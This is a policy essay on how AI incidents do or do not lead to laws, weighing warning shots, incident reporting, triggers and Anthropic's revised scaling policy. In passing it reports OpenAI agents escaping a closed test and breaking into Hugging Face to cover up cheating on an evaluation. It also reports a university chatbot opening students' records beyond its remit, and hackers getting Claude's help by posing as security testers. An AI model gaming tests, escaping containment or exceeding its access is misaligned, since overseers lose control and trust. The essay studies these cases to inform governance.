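| FRONTIER Act | Introduced on 23 July; a supporter sought a committee vote in September | The same |
| Hawley–Murphy liability bill | Introduced by 1 October | The same |
| Letter from 15 attorneys general | Sent in early August | Any binding order |
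| Alabama's investigation | Subpoena issued on 24 August | A finding, settlement or lawsuit |
| Senate hearing | Held on 30 September | A law based on it |
| Industry safety commitments | Signed on 29 September | Any means of enforcement |
| Super Intelligence Force | Announced on 4 October | Evidence of a lasting change in practice |

None of this is uptake yet. The bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. The hearing and the investigations could still supply evidence for the next attempt.

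Politics may be more favourable then. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI with data centres, so some of those voters may have been thinking only about their electricity bills.

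AI has also become an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, that the Senate was "acting too slowly". His letter proposed a select committee on AI and asked for a plan from the first day (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Van Hollen responded by proposing mandatory independent evaluation and liability for developers (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026). *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026) describes Senate Democrats as still debating how to set up guardrails quickly.

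Democrats will also control the power to subpoena, so a committee could order an executive to appear if he had declined an invitation, as Altman did. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) keeps a running list of the AI investigations Democrats have promised.

But Congress has taken a strong interest in AI before without passing a law. Schumer, then Senate majority leader, led a bipartisan effort in 2023. Hickok and Rotenberg think his mistake was doing much of the work behind closed doors.

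### Harms that did lead to laws

Other AI harms have led to binding law. In October 2023, a student at a Texas high school used AI to make fake nude images of classmates. One of those classmates, Elliston Berry, then campaigned for what became the Take It Down Act. The act makes publishing such images without consent a federal crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress passed it almost unanimously, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. Some AI laws can therefore pass even with a divided Congress and under this president.

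California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, followed the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida. He died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, and his mother sued the company that October. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025. Supporters later also cited Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025 and whose parents sued OpenAI. His death came after the bill was introduced but added to the pressure to pass it.

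Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. Operators don't start sending annual reports to the state until July 2027, so it will be some time before anyone can tell how well the procedures work.

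On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children altogether. The same deaths had prompted both bills, but only the less strict one became law.

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. In late December 2025 and January 2026, people on the social network X used Grok to undress women, and some children, in ordinary photographs. Campaigners had objected to smaller nudification apps for years, but Grok made the same ability available to a huge audience.

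In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act. The original proposal did not ban nudification apps, but legislators added a ban after the scandal. According to the Commission's December 2026 notice, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, the ban applies from 2 December and also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

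The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start in December 2027 and August 2028, 16 and 12 months later than in the original Act. The EU therefore acted on one warning while delaying rules for a much wider set of risks, and a count of new laws would miss that delay.

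### Misuse by hackers

Governments have done less about AI-assisted hacking than about the labs' own accidents, though hacking has hurt more organisations. The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 targeted about 30 organisations and breached a few of them. Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had got Claude to help by describing the attacks as legitimate security testing. A US House committee held a hearing the next month.

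Attacks then rose sharply in autumn 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, 2026, *Double Trouble*). That is about eight times the spring's daily rate. Many of these breaches probably involved AI, but nobody has established how many. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure since at least October, Newsweek reported.

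The known official response to the autumn attacks consists mostly of warnings like these. This may be less negligent than it sounds, because the British agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. If so, the remedy is for thousands of organisations to update their software and protect their passwords. An agency can advise them to do this, but most already knew they should.

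Agencies could check whether those organisations follow the advice by publishing the share of victims that had not fixed a known flaw and tracking whether it falls. If it does not fall, governments would have a case for making some of the advice compulsory.

### Proposals to slow development

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building its successors. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure, but it covered more than break-ins.

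Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. In November Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Labs would have to assess risks, accept outside tests and host evaluators, and the government could block dangerous training. A lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

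If a lab produced a much stronger model every six months and could do no useful work on the next one during the wait, each cycle would take a third to a half longer. In practice, people and older models would continue the work, so the delay would be smaller.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when companies shape regulation to serve themselves, often by making compliance too expensive for smaller rivals. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a small company cannot. But the wait would most affect the labs with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

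DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs, but the limits still protected the ozone layer. So Amodei's motives matter less than the details of the law. A rule that applied only to the largest developers, and did not let labs choose their evaluators, would be hard to call a barrier to small competitors.

### Why some cases led to laws

| Case | Main victims | Legislative opening | Time from event to law |
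|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nude images at a Texas school | Named children | A new bill with support from both parties | 19 months |
| Death of a chatbot user | A named child | A new state bill | 20 months |
| Grok's sexualised images | Women and children | An amendment already under negotiation | About 7 months |
| AI-run hacking campaign | About 30 organisations | None as direct | No dedicated law after 13 months |
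| OpenAI's break-in | Other technology companies | Several federal drafts | No law after nearly 5 months |

The first three cases had victims whom voters could picture, most of them children. The remedies were also narrow. A company can block fake nude images or add a procedure for responding to suicidal users without giving up its main product, whereas rules on testing and training affect how labs build every model. Legislators could also act without worrying about falling behind China, since few people think nudification apps help a country compete.

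These differences occur together, so five cases cannot show which of them matters most. The first three cases are also in the table because they led to laws, which many other AI harms have not. California's reporting law is an exception, because no comparable victims or disaster prompted it. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, asked experts for advice and signed a milder one a year later. This suggests a modest bill can sometimes pass without a disaster, though perhaps not in Congress.

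The lack of a law after the July break-in is weak evidence that governments will ignore it. None of the three successful cases had led to a law within five months of the event either. Even the Oil Pollution Act came 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill.

The new Congress will be a better test, but a law will still need Republican votes. Hickenlooper's letter says Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even with 56, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and eleven to help override a veto. Hawley is a likely supporter, but most Republicans at the September hearing were closer to the president's position.

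## Arguments and proposals: whether a future AI incident will bring change

The break-ins of 2026 have not yet led to a federal law, and people who study AI risk disagree about whether a worse incident would. They disagree partly about how governments behave and partly about how much would have to change.

### The hope for an unmistakable incident

Some people expect an AI incident to persuade those who weren't persuaded by arguments. In the LessWrong discussion *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, one writer imagines developers catching a model doing things that only make sense as an attempt to subvert security and escape. The writer doesn't claim this is likely, but thinks it would be an adequate warning because it would show that the model was both very capable and clearly misaligned.

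*Preparing for a Warning Shot* gives a reason to expect visible failures. Models are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one may misbehave seriously before it is any good at hiding it. Early writers on AI safety, by contrast, often assumed that AI would go from seeming safe to causing a catastrophe too quickly for any warning.

OpenAI's agents came close to the imagined case when they broke into Hugging Face. But they were mainly trying to get away with cheating on a test, and a sceptic can treat that as a fault to fix in the next version. The pseudonymous writer Gwern described this problem in 2023, after a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney behaved alarmingly. In a comment that a reader of *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* reproduces, Gwern argues that a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation, so what one person sees as a warning another can see as an "easily patched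 minor bug".

What people conclude from an incident may depend on how well they have prepared for it. The same essay describes how its author was convinced at once by ChatGPT that AI more capable than humans would arrive within a lifetime. The author had already spent years working out what such an advance would mean, so most of the change in thinking came before ChatGPT. By this account, several earlier warnings failed because experts could not agree on what they were seeing. Even a dramatic incident might therefore change little unless people have worked out in advance what it would show.

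### The pandemic as a trial run

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of superintelligent AI, thought governments had already failed an easier test. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) recalls urging people in the effective altruism movement to use COVID-19 as practice for AI. One goal was a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them.

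Banning this research should have been far easier than restraining AI. Governments paid for much of it, few people had a stake in continuing it, and a pandemic had just killed millions. Yet governments did not ban it, and American agencies were still funding it. Soares concluded that governments would do no better with AI, where companies stand to make enormous sums and the danger is harder to demonstrate.

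Several readers asked what people had done to improve pandemic policy. One said that $30 billion for pandemic preparedness was dropped from a US spending bill because it lacked grassroots support. Another, who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain, had found the government easy to influence. If people made little effort, their failure would be weaker evidence than Soares supposed.

The history of gain-of-function research is also more mixed than the argument implies. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at its own laboratories, the US government paused funding for some of these experiments. These near misses did bring change, but the government lifted the pause in December 2017. In May 2025 President Trump, who blamed COVID-19 on a Chinese laboratory, ordered agencies to stop funding the most dangerous experiments in countries such as China, and to suspend them at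 home until there was a new policy. The order came five years after the pandemic began and falls well short of a global ban.

Critics of Soares also listed successes in dealing with threats. Governments and companies fixed the Y2K date bug before it did much harm, the United States paid to secure nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union, and astronomers now track dangerous asteroids. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at MIRI, replied that controlling superintelligent AI would be harder than any of these, so a government would have to perform better than any government ever has.

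Much of the dispute stems from this disagreement about how difficult the problem is. The precedents are encouraging if incident reporting and compulsory testing would make AI reasonably safe, but not if safety requires a worldwide halt, because none of them led to anything close to that. Soares admitted that he didn't really understand why anyone would think small interventions could be enough.

An incident might also lead the labs to slow down without a new law, a possibility that came up in the discussion but that Soares's argument about governments leaves out. One reader cited a prediction market that gave a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. That figure looks too low after OpenAI's pauses in training and the AI employees' open letter in 2026.

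### What an AI incident would need

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, the LessWrong essay of 2026, breaks the question into eight criteria for an event that leads to effective action:

1. *Likely.* The event has a reasonable chance of happening.
2. *Timely.* It happens while prevention is still possible.
3. *Visceral.* It makes a strong impression.
4. *Sudden.* People experience it as a single moment.
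5. *Unexpected.* It goes well beyond what they already thought plausible.
6. *Attributed to AI.* They believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did.
7. *Backlash.* It turns them against further AI development.
8. *Response available.* Somebody has a workable policy ready, and well-placed people support it.

The essay applies the first seven to several kinds of event but leaves out the eighth, which depends more on campaigners than on the event.

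| Event | In its favour | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic started with AI's help | Sudden and terrible | Investigators might never prove AI's part, and doctors would want AI to help fight it |
| AI in military command | Already happening | Gradual and mostly secret, and soldiers find it useful |
| Armed robots used against people | Frightening pictures | Each step seems small, and people may blame the police or the manufacturer |
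| Much better software for drones | One drone might beat ten | Armies would want it for themselves |
| Cyberattack on essential services | Disrupts daily life | People have expected one for years and would turn to AI for defence |

If AI helped someone cause a pandemic, the biggest difficulty would be proving it. A developer might find in its records that somebody had asked its model for help, but a careful attacker could split the work among several accounts or use a model that nobody monitors. With military uses, the difficulty is that the public may not object. Ukraine's General Staff credits ground robots with reducing casualties by up to 30%, and people who see robots destroyed in place of soldiers are likely to support using more of them.

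Two cyberattacks show how much the reaction to an incident depends on who feels its effects. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved.

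People had expected an attack like the one on Colonial Pipeline for years, but the US government still responded when it happened. Within about three weeks, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline companies to report cyberattacks within 12 hours. The order was narrow and did nothing to restrain hacking tools.

This suggests the criteria are not all necessary. Fake nude images spread gradually, and campaigners had warned about them for years, but Congress still passed the Take It Down Act. California did not need a disaster to pass its law on reporting AI incidents. Several moderate incidents may also have the same effect as one shocking event, since a series of similar disasters is more likely to open a policy window than a single one.

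The essay concludes that people should act now because there may well be no warning shot that produces an appropriate response. But its writers want a halt to the development of more capable general-purpose AI, so they would not count a law like the pipeline order as success. They may be right that no incident will bring about a halt, and the evidence for that is much stronger than the evidence that incidents achieve nothing.

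### Gradual change and resilience

Others expect progress in small steps. One reply to Soares noted that campaigners in ordinary American politics allow six to ten years for a significant law and expect many failures before it passes. The law that lets Medicare negotiate drug prices followed an eight-year campaign that cost one foundation $100 million. The Montreal Protocol also began with modest limits, which governments later tightened.

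The obvious objection is that AI may not allow ten years. Dario Amodei's answer is to slow development without stopping it. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which a lab adopts a good practice and its rivals copy it to compete for staff and customers. For example, Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice attracted them.

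Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful management and moderate caution can make superintelligent AI safe. On this view, a lab that races to stay ahead so that others will copy its safety practices also pushes them to race. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. Other labs have clearly copied Anthropic by publishing safety frameworks after it did, but that does not show that the frameworks are good enough.

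A third approach puts less weight on controlling the labs. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so restraining a few companies would not be enough. They also think that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. This develops an argument from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet.

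Resilience also protects against dangers unrelated to AI. Suppose backup controls for a water system cost $10 million and would prevent a $100 million loss from an AI-driven attack that has a 5% chance of happening. The expected saving is $5 million, which is too little to justify the purchase. But if the controls would also prevent a $60 million loss from an ordinary fault that has a 10% chance of happening, the total expected saving is $11 million. The owner can then justify buying them without settling the argument about AI.

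Organisations are bad at preparing for disasters, as the American record on disaster mitigation shows. Attackers can use a new AI model the day it comes out, whereas a hospital may need years to replace its computers. Slow organisations may therefore delay AI's benefits more than its harms.

The gap may be widening in the most important places. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Resilience also helps least with the danger that worries Soares most, an AI that could overcome any defences people had prepared. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can give people valuable time, so resilience and slowing down are less opposed than they sound.

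### How far the military record applies

A lab that reads about another lab's break-in is in much the same position as an army studying a foreign war. Someone else suffered the harm, and acting on the lesson would be expensive and disrupt existing plans. Armies most readily accepted lessons that had a senior sponsor and helped them do what they already wanted to do. Labs will probably behave the same way. Better monitoring prevents embarrassing break-ins and lets a lab continue its research, so it should spread faster than any measure that delays a release.

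Competition, however, affects armies and AI labs differently. It eventually favours armies that learn, because an army that ignores a useful lesson risks losing to an enemy that learned it, whereas a lab that slows down in response to a warning risks losing customers to a competitor that did not. Arms control is a closer comparison for restraint than the adoption of new weapons. The military cases are therefore likely to make labs look more willing to restrain themselves than they are.

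AI also advances faster. The US Army took nine years after the Yom Kippur War to arrive at a doctrine it kept. If labs produce a much stronger model every six months, a law that takes 20 months, like California's on chatbots, arrives three model generations after the event that prompted it. The interval between models may be shrinking. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because AI was helping. But software is quicker to fix than an army, and OpenAI shut down its main research model within days of learning what it had done.

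Armies get their most convincing tests from an enemy. No enemy tests whether a lab can keep control of its model, although hackers do test defences against misuse. Still, a lab can run far more realistic tests than a cavalry regiment could in 1910. It can put a model in a simulated network and see whether the model breaks out, much as the Royal Navy could fire at targets. But it can't safely rehearse losing control of a model much more capable than any it has built.

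A defence minister can order an army to change, at least on paper, and can inspect its records. Because the AI labs are privately owned, governments have much less power over them and depend on them for most of the evidence. But only a few companies build the most capable models, and a chief executive who takes a warning seriously has the authority and budget that most military reformers lacked.

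Finally, a warning can speed up the thing it warns about. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, Congress passed a large education bill within a year, and the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959. The United States acted fast because the remedy was to compete harder. A Chinese breakthrough in AI, or an attack by a hostile state using AI, could speed up AI development in the same way. After the hacking campaign of 2025, Anthropic argued that the abilities the hackers had used also made its model crucial for defence, which may well be true but is also an argument for building more such models.

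### Reporting, investigation and public answers

Most proposals would strengthen one or two of the five steps between an event and lasting change: noticing the event, interpreting it, deciding on a response, implementing it and retaining it. Compulsory reporting mainly strengthens the first. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a reporting system based on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

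Before releasing one of the most capable models, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model cannot help a non-expert find and exploit security flaws. Any event that weakened one of these claims would count as an incident, so near misses would be included. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, examine the model and require every relevant developer to fix the problem, so the scheme also covers the later steps.

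Ortega's proposal covers only models that the public can use, but Ortega notes that the same method could work for internal ones. If it had been applied to internal models, and OpenAI had claimed that its agents could not reach the internet from their test, the agents would have disproved the claim when they did so in late May. A prompt report would then have reached the government well before the attack on Hugging Face, but only if the staff who noticed had recognised what happened as an incident.

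AI incidents often don't bring change. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes auditing a university's chatbot, which was supposed to answer general questions but had begun opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed it and recorded nothing, because nobody had told them to. The EU's AI Act wouldn't have required a report either. August wants labs to register their models, report incidents by a fixed deadline and let independent auditors into their test environments.

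Hospitals have a similar problem. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospital reporting systems captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. In most of the missed cases, staff had not thought the event needed reporting. Ortega's definition could help because it ties incidents to specific written claims.

A reporting system can also fail because it collects more reports than its staff can sort. According to August, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. If there were 30,000 and each took an hour to sort, the work would occupy about 17 people for a year. A large lab can afford that many staff, but a small government office might not keep up.

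Aviation has the best incident reporting of any industry, yet it recently failed to act on clear warnings. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near Reagan National Airport in Washington came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The Federal Aviation Administration had these records but left the helicopter route open. In January 2025, an army helicopter hit an airliner there, killing 67 people.

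The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which published those figures, is the usual model for an independent AI investigator. Its work affects how people interpret an accident. The board can demand evidence, usually spends a year or more investigating a major accident, and does not regulate or punish anyone. Courts may not use its reports in lawsuits for damages, which makes companies more willing to cooperate. By comparison, METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI and were there by invitation.

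The NTSB cannot order changes, so its influence depends on how others respond to its recommendations. The Department of Transportation must answer each one in writing within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. By the board's own count, recipients have adopted about four in five of its recommendations. That rate is impressive, but many of the recommended changes were cheap and uncontroversial.

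An expensive recommendation took much longer to carry out. After a collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board began calling for equipment that would stop a train automatically before it hit another. Railroads resisted for decades because of the cost. In September 2008, a commuter train hit a freight train in the Los Angeles suburb of Chatsworth and killed 25 people. About a month later, President Bush signed a law requiring the equipment on many lines, and railroads finished installing it in December 2020.

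The duty to answer did not force anyone to act for 39 years, but the board kept the recommendation open, so Congress had a solution ready when the disaster came. An AI investigator might be most useful in the same way. It would probably get cheap fixes adopted quickly, and it could keep detailed proposals for expensive ones on file until the politics changed. However, installation took another 12 years, and a delay that long may not be tolerable for AI.

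Reporting between countries is at an earlier stage. In September, the White House and China agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Like the notification convention adopted after Chernobyl, the hotline may have been achievable because it requires little of either side.

### Exercises and protection for staff

Exercises are meant to improve implementation, and the evidence for them depends on what people practise. Staff at Southmead Hospital in Bristol rehearsed an emergency in which a baby's shoulder gets stuck during birth. Afterwards, the share of these births in which the baby was injured fell from 9.3% to 2.3%. The study compared one hospital before and after training, so other improvements may have contributed, but the drop was large and staff had practised the exact task.

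Exercises that end in a report have a worse record. In 2016 the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a flu pandemic and found the country unprepared. By June 2020, several months into COVID-19, officials had completed only eight of its 22 recommendations.

Labs would benefit from practicing stopping something expensive. An unannounced drill could measure the delay between an alert and a shutdown, which was several hours at OpenAI in July. Repeating the drill every few months would show whether the company was keeping its new habits and would help it retain them, a problem few of the other proposals address.

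Protecting people who raise alarms helps with the first step, getting news to those who can decide. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that required air traffic controllers to report safety problems, kept the reports confidential and protected the controllers from punishment for reporting. Reports rose from 15 in the previous year to 980 in the law's first year, and there is no reason to think that the danger had grown by anything like that much. Because the law introduced the duty and the protection together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

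Protection that starts only after a dismissal looks much weaker. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars American public companies from punishing staff who report fraud. By 2008 the government had ruled for the employee in 17 of 1,273 complaints, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Some of the others ended in settlements and some were surely unfounded, but few employees would risk their careers for so small a chance of a ruling in their favor.

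Anthropic (2026) publishes a policy against retaliation alongside its safety framework, and California's AI law protects some staff who report catastrophic risks. The dismissals at OpenAI show the limits of such rules, because a company can say it fired someone for mishandling information and outsiders usually can't check. A confidential channel to a regulator or an outside investigator would let staff report a danger without first having to show that they hadn't mishandled information.

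### Triggers and the promise to pause

A trigger agreed in advance is meant to make the decision before there is any pressure to get it wrong. American stock exchanges, for example, stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. This happened four times in March 2020, and nobody had to argue about whether to stop. Economists still debate whether such halts calm the market, but the trigger itself works because the measurement is clear, the pause is short and the rule applies to everybody.

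Triggers work less well when the parties they bind can decide whether to apply them. Countries that use the euro agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of national income or face a disciplinary procedure. France and Germany broke the limit, and in November 2003 finance ministers suspended the procedure against both.

Anthropic's promise to pause had the second kind of design. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. The company promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with a version without that promise.

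Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. The second reason was an "anti-regulatory political climate" in which governments had moved slowly. The third was that no single company could put in place some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need. It cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

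Much of this was due to competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments that depend on what competitors do.

The old promise was also weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. The clause first covered only an extreme emergency, but Anthropic broadened it in the second version. The policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive measures or a pause.

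Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, at first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer honesty to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own policies. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many informed outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some no longer put any value on labs' safety commitments.

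Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added new forms of disclosure. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a list of safety goals on which it grades itself. These disclosures should help people notice and interpret a danger, but they don't replace the old promise, which was about what Anthropic would decide to do in response.

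In November Anthropic slowed down anyway. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Eadicicco (2026) adds in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the training delay.

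Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead, so the delay shows that a lab can give up a real advantage without waiting for its rivals. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which suggests that investors did not mind, though the shares may have risen for other reasons. But the company chose the timing and length of its own delay. It will also wait 14 days before using a new leading model for research on more capable ones, less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei suggests the law might impose on everyone. The difference roughly indicates how much longer a lab might be willing to wait if its competitors had to wait too.

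Amodei also wants the government to block training or release when a model reaches certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would remove the problem of competition among American companies, but not the ambiguity Anthropic ran into. Triggers based on events would be easier to apply. Experts may argue for months about whether a model knows enough biology to be dangerous, but whether an agent has reached the internet from a closed test is a yes-or-no question. A law could require the lab to stop the test when that happens, report it within a day and get an outsider's agreement before restarting. Such a law would have required OpenAI to stop its test in May.
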